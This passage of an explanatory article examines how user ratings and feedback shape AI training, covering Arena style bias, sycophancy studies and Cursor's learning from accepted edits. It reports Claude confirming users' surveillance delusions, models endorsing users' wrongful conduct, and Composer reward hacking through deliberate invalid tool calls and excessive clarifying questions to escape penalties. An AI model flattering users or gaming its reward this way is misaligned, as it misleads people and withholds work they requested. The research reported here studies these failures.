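The correction changed the ranks of some models considerably:

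| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style helps to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model, had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the leading model stayed first after the correction for style, so voters were not judging by appearance alone. The correction may also remove some real quality because, as LMSYS acknowledged, an answer that sets out its reasoning may be both longer and better.

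A later analysis by Arena (the site's current name) also covered emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

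Cheerful replies may also have been better in other ways, so these figures don't prove that people voted for them because of their tone. The figures also don't show whether voters favoured replies that agreed with them, because Gemini rated only the chatbot's tone and ignored what the user had said.

### Llama 4 and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. This puzzled users, who did not find it better than models ranked below it. A possible reason, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI reports that this version, when asked what time it was, replied with bulleted options, bold text and emoji. It was also among the models that lost rank when Arena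 controlled for style, tone and emoji.

Surge AI then reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If every vote had a winner, two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, so taken literally, the figure would mean that Arena votes are no help in predicting which answers Surge's reviewers consider good. But Surge sells human evaluations and benefits if customers distrust free votes. Arena's founders had also found earlier that visitors and expert raters agreed well.

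Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the ranking favoured a few large companies. The researchers came from Stanford, MIT, other universities and Cohere, according to 404 Media. Cohere develops language models, so it competes with those companies. The paper reports that some developers could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

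Private testing can inflate a ranking through luck. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by measurement error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. The site's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, a policy that Willison quotes. According to The Decoder, they also denied that submitting many versions automatically gives an advantage. New votes after release would remove the effect of luck. But Willison objected that a company could still submit dozens of models and publish only the favourite, which encourages it to design models to please voters. New votes cannot correct for this, because voters do like the chosen version best.

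Access to voting data was also unequal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. In its experiments, even limited additional Arena data improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. This is a relative gain on a separate test, so it doesn't show how far a model would climb in live voting. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the user experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of the best models.

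### Thumbs ratings in conversations with Claude

Arena voters often judge an answer they will never act on, whereas people who rate a chatbot in ordinary use may have asked about their own marriage or health. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined such conversations at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study that found sycophancy in annotators' choices.

The team studied what it calls situational disempowerment. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it leaves users with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for this to happen. They distinguished three forms:

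| Form | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions and actions in different areas of life |

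Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

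Of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for reality distortion. Severe potential for each of the other two forms was rarer but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

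Claude usually validated a suspicion the user already had, rather than introducing a false belief itself, and the user then built on its reply. In one group of severe cases, users described being followed or watched, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it was not simply that people give better ratings when they talk about relationships.

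Users gave lower ratings when they recognised the harm. Some sent a message that Claude had drafted for them, then came back regretting it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs-up was much lower than average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. But it was above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. Thumbs ratings can therefore penalise a harm that the user notices before the conversation ends, but a user who still holds a false belief has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

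These ratings are limited evidence of what people prefer. Each applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply. People who want reassurance may also be easier to please than people who want working code. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. The new models may have contributed, but users were also revealing more personal distress. Better models may also have attracted fewer complaints about basic errors, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

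The team also tested whether an Anthropic preference model (another name for a reward model), trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would reinforce such behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 test conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times, and the preference model chose among the answers. Choosing from more answers did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model therefore lacked the clear bias that users' thumbs would suggest, but it did not correct the behaviour either. The prompts were artificial, so the result is only loosely comparable with the ratings from real conversations.

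### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared models' advice with people's, then tested the effect of the models' advice in experiments. It studied approval of the user's conduct, which earlier tests of sycophancy had mostly missed. For example, if a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user while contradicting them.

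The team gave 11 models three sets of material and measured how often they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Models did so 49% more often than people, which is the paper's main result. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the average model exceeded this by 48%. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so these figures appear to be percentage points. If so, the average model endorsed the user about 87% of the time.

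This rate covers only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. The median model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests, so most replies took no clear position. Cheng and colleagues excluded the unclear replies because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality, according to the 2025 preprint. When the team counted these replies in other ways, models still endorsed users much more often than people did.

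The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The human rate is 0% because the researchers selected the posts that way, so even a fair judge who occasionally disagreed with Reddit would score above it. A rate of 51% is harder to explain that way, and the finding held when the researchers used paid crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline instead. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a position.

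The tests ran between March and August 2025 on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates describe that earlier generation.

### What approval does to people

In three experiments, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 2,405 American participants to receive approving or disapproving replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of approval, in points on seven-point scales (the trust scales ran from 0 to 7).

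| Participants' rating | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
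| I would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, approval made people about 25% more certain that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They also said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. In the imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. Those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the messages, compared with 50% for those who had read approving ones.

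Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI explained little of the difference. A warm, informal style did not change how approval affected people's judgement of the dispute. In one of the studies of imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants trusted the reply more than participants who thought an AI had written it, but it did not influence their judgement more. Labelling replies as machine-written is therefore unlikely to protect users from flattery.

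The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. According to the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of each difference may come from the second chatbot's condemnation, which could have made people doubt themselves, feel guilty or dislike the chatbot. In the live chat, the researchers asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so the disapproving chatbot must sometimes have criticised people who had done nothing wrong. The experiments show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not that they prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The researchers considered neutral replies, but found that readers often took them as approval.

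The outcomes were also intentions, which participants reported straight after a single conversation. Nobody checked whether they later apologised or used the chatbot again.

Still, the difference in quality ratings is large enough for training to amplify. The published margin of error for the live chat implies that ratings varied between people by about 1.4 points. If they were normally distributed, a randomly chosen user of the approving chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. A reward based only on such ratings would not reflect the lower willingness to make amends.

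### Time spent and well-being

Time spent is weaker evidence of a user's opinion than a rating, because it shows only that the user stayed. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on how ChatGPT use relates to well-being. In one, researchers used automated tools to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. The other was a randomised trial in which close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT under different experimental settings for 28 days.

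In the analysis of conversations, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. This matters for the choice of product metric. If one user in a hundred chats for three hours a day and the others for ten minutes each, that user accounts for about 15% of the total time but only 1% of daily users. A company that optimises total time therefore gives its heaviest users about 15 times as much weight as a company that optimises the number of daily users, and some of those heavy users may be the ones who depend on the product most.

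But heavy use may not have made heavy users more emotional, since people who are already lonely or distressed may talk to a chatbot more. The trial can separate cause from effect for the settings that the researchers assigned at random. Phang and colleagues found that voice conversations did not uniformly benefit or harm well-being, and that the effect depended on factors such as people's initial emotional state and their total time using ChatGPT.

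If participants in a randomised trial choose how much to chat, a link between longer use and worse well-being is still only a correlation. To test the effect of heavy use directly, researchers would have to assign some people to chat for longer or ask heavy users to cut down.

A trial of this size would also struggle to detect harm to a small minority. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment. If that is right, a random sample of 1,000 users would contain one or two of them.

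### Users who notice flattery

Some people dislike flattery, particularly when it is obvious. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people interact with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and that either adapted its position to theirs or kept its own. People found the complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it adapted, but they trusted the neutral one more when it did.

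This only partly contradicts the Science experiments. In the first experiment, approval raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply had a warm, human-like style. Both results suggest that people become suspicious when agreement comes with compliments. Ratings might then teach a model to drop the compliments but keep agreeing, which users would find harder to detect.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how users discuss sycophancy, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, which it praised. Others pretended to be a different person, or put the same question to Claude or Gemini. One person gave up a project after realising that their confidence in it had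 come from ChatGPT's praise.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the Reddit discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10% expressed positive ones. Users who valued the validation included people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. The researchers conclude that removing all such behaviour may be a mistake. Their percentages come from word lists, which cannot reliably distinguish praise for sycophancy from praise for ordinary kindness, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users.

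The study also shows why a developer might underestimate how many people object. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions that tell ChatGPT to be more critical. Other users had learned to skip the compliments, moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Users can do all of this without pressing a thumbs-down button, and those who leave give no more ratings. Some dissatisfaction appears only in what people type next, when they rephrase a question to hide the answer they hope for or tell the chatbot to stop agreeing with them.

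## Feedback inferred from ordinary conversations

People who never press a thumbs-down button often tell a chatbot what is wrong with its answer by correcting a mistake, rephrasing the question or asking for a missing detail. Occasionally, they say thanks. Several research groups now collect these follow-up messages as feedback, much as coding tools learn from programmers' edits to suggested code.

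For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections, Chatbot Arena and WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first. WildChat's creators had offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, and very little of it was positive. The definition of feedback was broad enough that asking the model to label the y-axis of a plot counted as negative, because it implied that the first plot fell short.

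### What a follow-up message reveals

A thumbs-down shows only that something displeased the user, but in a message the user can name the fault and explain how to repair it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the extra detail helps. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to difficult prompts, mostly about code and mathematics, and had another model insert an error into each. One error changed a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, given different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they repaired the error.

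| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A user who writes "something is wrong" gives about as much information as a thumbs-down. For the smaller model, full instructions were worth three times as much. Users can also give feedback after they have acted on the answer, as some Claude users did when they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted.

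### WildReward

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to train a reward model without preference pairs. They first had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. That is much less feedback than Liu and colleagues found, probably because the two teams used different criteria for what counts as feedback.

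For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It had to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong. Peng and colleagues then relabelled neutral messages as positive if they closely resembled a positive message within two turns, which added about 12,300 examples. They also corrected 572 labels where users had complained about a justified refusal. Discarding the remaining neutral messages left 186,000 examples.

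"Positive engagement" is the most doubtful label. It covers relevant follow-up questions, on the assumption that engaged users are satisfied. But people also ask questions because an answer was incomplete, and Liu and colleagues count requests for missing information as negative. Like Chai's reward for continued conversation, the label can favour an answer that leaves the user needing to ask more.

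Like thumbs ratings, these labels do not come in pairs, so Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression, which predicts a position on an ordered scale without assuming that the steps are equally large. They numbered the four remaining levels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). For each answer, the network estimates the probability that the user's reaction, y, lies above each of the first three levels. The loss adds up three yes-or-no predictions:

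loss = −Σ [ b_k log P(y > k) + (1 − b_k) log(1 − P(y > k)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

where b_k is 1 if the actual reaction was above level k and 0 otherwise. The score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so the answer scores 2.7. The loss is 0.84 if the user showed positive engagement (level 3), 1.24 if the user corrected an error (level 2), and 3.44 if the user rejected the answer outright (level 1).

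The team trained two versions, based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight conventional reward models. For each test, the table compares the larger version with the conventional model that did best on that test.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
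| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward came first on two of the seven tests, both of which measure factual accuracy. The hard level of RM-Bench also tests whether a reward model scores answers higher for length and irrelevant style. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that are wrong. If so, their feedback would differ from Chatbot Arena votes, which tend to favour longer answers. But WildReward is built on Qwen3, which is newer than the eight conventional reward models, all from 2024. Without a Qwen3 reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs, it is hard to say how much of WildReward's advantage came from the users' messages.

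The comparison of user numbers is cleaner. With the same amount of data, reward models learned more when the messages came from ten times as many people. This supports the argument that a small group of annotators is too narrow a source of feedback.

WildReward also worked as a training signal. Llama 3.1 8B generated eight answers to each prompt, WildReward scored them, and the team used DPO to train Llama towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. Llama's average over six tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and writing rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the answers instead.

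### Silence and selection bias

Peng and colleagues could discard neutral messages because they also had complaints to learn from. A developer who counts clicks or copied answers sees only positive reactions or none. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with such data. The first is that, as with thumbs and emoji, a missing reaction doesn't mean the user disapproved. The second is selection bias, meaning that some answers draw reactions more readily than others. For example, people copy a useful fact into a document but seldom copy friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it.

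The team's method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to react to it. A copy (Y = 1) requires both. If p is the probability that the user liked the answer and t the probability of being inclined to react, the chance of a copy is p × t. When the user copies nothing, the probability that they liked the answer anyway is

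q = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

In a hypothetical example, users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of chatty ones, but they are inclined to copy 90% of the factual answers and 5% of the chatty ones.

| Answer | Liked (p) | Inclined to copy (t) | Copied (pt) | Liked, if not copied (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.80 | 0.90 | 72% | 0.29 |
| Chatty | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.79 |

A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked would rate the factual answer 18 times as highly as the chatty one. ImplicitRM instead counts an uncopied factual answer as 29% liked and an uncopied chatty one as 79%. Averaged over copied and uncopied cases, both kinds of answer are again 80% liked.

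Nobody knows p and t, so two networks estimate them during training. These estimates are the method's weak point because the data contain only the product of p and t. A copy rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users like an answer and 5% are inclined to copy it, or equally that 5% like it and 80% are inclined to copy it. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased only if the estimated probabilities are correct. A developer could get some independent evidence by asking a random sample of silent users for their opinion.

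The experiments simulated silence by hiding some of the positive ratings in three datasets with known ratings, then tested how well a reward model recovered the originals. On a measure where 1 is perfect, treating blanks as dislikes scored 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55, while ImplicitRM scored 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79. ImplicitRM was built on an existing reward model, so it did not learn preferences from the blanks and positives alone. Real silence may also follow patterns that the simulation lacked, such as the biases Meta found in the thumbs ratings for its AI characters.

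### Where learning from follow-ups helped, and where it did not

Liu and colleagues were less successful than Peng and colleagues. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write better answers, either with or without seeing the complaint. They then fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. For comparison, they also used new answers to randomly chosen messages, and tried KTO, which used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. These are the results with WildChat data, where higher scores are better:

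| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, it did worse than ignoring the complaint, and Vicuna scored below its starting point. Liu and colleagues suspect that WildBench users state clearly what they want, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows their instructions less closely.

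Some of the noise came from the software that looked for feedback. It found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had labelled themselves, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback by their labels.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They gave models 1,000 real follow-up messages and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each revised answer dealt with the complaint. Including the message raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. But when the same judge compared two revisions directly, and only the one written with feedback had succeeded, it preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. They found that judges favoured changes in style over corrections of substance.

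This is a serious objection to using a language model as the only judge, but it does not overturn the results of Liu and colleagues, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. Their evidence from real users is also weaker than their evidence from inserted errors. People who checked whether an answer had dealt with the complaint agreed well with the judge for inserted errors (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly for real messages (0.24). An answer can also satisfy a complaint that was mistaken.

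### Treating different kinds of feedback differently

Feedback can be useful in one conversation but not apply to other users. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe may then say it should be vegan, but the next person who wants pasta may eat meat. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out such personal requests, only 48% of the real feedback remained.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that keeps some of this feedback for limited use. SLIFT splits each message into parts and classifies each part by how it relates to the original request. A "Fix" is something every good answer needed, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is an extra that is compatible with the request, such as an analogy from cooking. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it. In WildReward's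 data, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the parts as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the model. The first learns from the Fixes and changes how the model answers by default. The second reads each finished answer and either leaves it alone or requests a Spec improvement. With Ministral3-14B, this raised the score on an instruction-following test from about 66% to 70%. Training the default behaviour on both Fixes and Specs gave 68%. Without the examples that taught the second add-on to leave good answers alone, the score fell to 58%, below that of the untrained model. Gains on held-out WildChat messages were only about one percentage point.

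Li and colleagues also compared feedback from real and simulated users. An AI annotator judged the feedback relevant, specific and usable in 50% of the real tasks and 97% of the simulated ones. Methods that do well with simulated users may therefore work less well in a deployed product.

Sorting messages by type does not identify users who are wrong. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma": feedback that differs sharply from a model's predictions may be valuable new knowledge or a user's error, and the model has no way to distinguish them. The paper's system trains the model directly only on groups of messages close to its predictions. It uses the rest to train a separate critic that comments on draft answers. On one set of tasks with simulated users, the phi-4 model scored 46.5 before training, 32.6 after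 DPO on all the data and 52.6 with this system. A drawback is that the feedback excluded from direct training may be what the model most needs to learn.

### Sycophancy and other harms

None of these studies reports a test for sycophancy, manipulation or emotional dependence among its main results, but the method gives reason to look for them. When a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, WildReward can label the reply as an error correction, and when a user gives thanks for false reassurance, it can label the reply as explicit satisfaction. WildReward does well on factual tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but those tests do not examine how it scores an answer that gives in to a mistaken user. ImplicitRM would not remove the problem either, because it estimates what users liked.

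The studies also examined harmful requests. ImplicitRM improved models' scores on three safety tests, but the "preferences" in that experiment were existing labels for how harmful an answer was, so the result is weak evidence of how real users react. WildReward's refusal check is more informative. The 572 corrected labels made up only 0.3% of the data, yet without them the 4-billion-parameter version preferred a justified refusal in 28.5% of test cases instead of 90.4%. The correction also made the model more likely to prefer refusals of harmless requests, which Peng and colleagues do not discuss. It preferred the helpful answer in 72% of those cases, compared with 97% without the correction.

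Praise, like complaints, can mislead. Liu and colleagues found that messages whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for answering improper requests. Peng and colleagues' refusal check covered only negative reactions, so it would have missed users thanking the model for an answer it should have refused to give. Users can also deliberately steer a model through their feedback.

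## Coding assistants: accepted edits as reward

A programmer's response to a suggested edit is easier to interpret than a chat user's thanks, which leaves the model's developer to guess what pleased the user. An accepted edit goes into a file the programmer is working on, where it soon has to run with the rest of the code. Of the user signals that companies train on, acceptance is probably the closest to the result the user wants.

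Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two models on programmers' responses to their edits. Tab suggests the next edit as the programmer types, and Composer carries out whole requests by editing files and running commands. The company described its methods in two blog posts, which also contain its self-reported performance figures.

### Tab and the acceptance threshold

Cursor Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains that wrong suggestions distract programmers. A better model only partly solves this, because the programmer's next step sometimes can't be predicted from the code written so far. In those cases,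 the editor should show nothing.

In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a separate filter to decide which suggestions to show. The filter scored each suggestion using 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing unwanted suggestions, so it built the decision into the reward.

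In the simplified example that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. Any threshold t can be set by giving a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. A company that wanted fewer interruptions could use +0.5 and −0.5, which would set the threshold at 50%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

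Cursor releases a version of the model, called a checkpoint, then records which suggestions users accept and uses the resulting rewards to update the model. The update calculation is only valid for suggestions from the version being updated, so Cursor has to release each checkpoint before it can collect the data for the next one. In September 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes for the same amount of use, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but were interrupted less often. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

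### Composer: a new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Cursor's larger model. Developers usually train coding models in simulations of a programmer's computer. The Cursor team argues that the person instructing the model is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that training on real use avoids the errors of simulating that person.

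In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if performance has not dropped significantly. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several versions a day. The signal is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of data.

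Cursor has not published the full reward formula. Its post says that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes, and gives these results from A/B testing Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. If users complained about 10% of replies before and the change is relative, they would complain about 9.7% afterwards. Cursor did not report the original rates, the margins of error, the number of users or how long an edit had to last to count. The shorter wait may also have made users less likely to complain.

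### How Composer avoided penalties

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never produce a negative reward. Cursor corrected this by treating those examples as failures.

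In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and Composer began making far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

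In both cases, Composer had learned to avoid a negative reward by not doing the work. For Tab, a reward of zero for showing nothing makes sense because the user has not asked for anything. A Composer user has made a request, so avoiding it is a failure. If a good edit earned +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, training would favour asking a question whenever an edit had less than a 50% chance of being good, even if the request was clear. If a question instead earned −0.4, training would favour attempting the edit whenever its chance of being good was above 30%.

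Meta had the opposite problem with its AI characters. A reward model undervalued clarifying questions because users seldom rated them. The way a developer treats responses that nobody has judged can therefore affect whether training encourages or discourages questions.

Longer tasks make it harder for a model to learn from a single final reward. In its post on a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor explains that one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls hardly affects that reward. The company therefore inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond as it would with the hint. Reward hacking occurs in simulated training too. Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).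 Cursor warned that these tasks had led to more reward hacking, which it found with automated monitoring tools.

### Why the faults were easier to notice

A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, who are trying to get something done and object when the model gets in their way, so that each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report.

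This argument depends on a condition they state themselves, that the reward truly captures what users want. It also works best for faults that users notice. Both of Composer's hacks left users without the work they had requested, and both affected things Cursor could count, namely invalid tool calls and the share of responses containing edits. In the A/B test of GPT-4o, users seemed to like the new version that flattered them, so OpenAI's metrics didn't show a problem.

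Programmers can also test code in a way that chat users cannot test advice about a relationship. If a program crashes, the programmer can see that the assistant was wrong to say it works, however polite the explanation. But testing doesn't offer this protection when the code appears to work and the defect only causes trouble months later.

### What acceptance misses

Some users accept code without checking it. Under Tab's simplified reward, a plausible but faulty suggestion earns more on average than showing nothing if more than a quarter of users accept it unread. For example, if 30% accept it and everyone else rejects it, it earns an average of 0.05. A correct suggestion would still earn more, so the reward encourages the model to guess when it has nothing good to offer.

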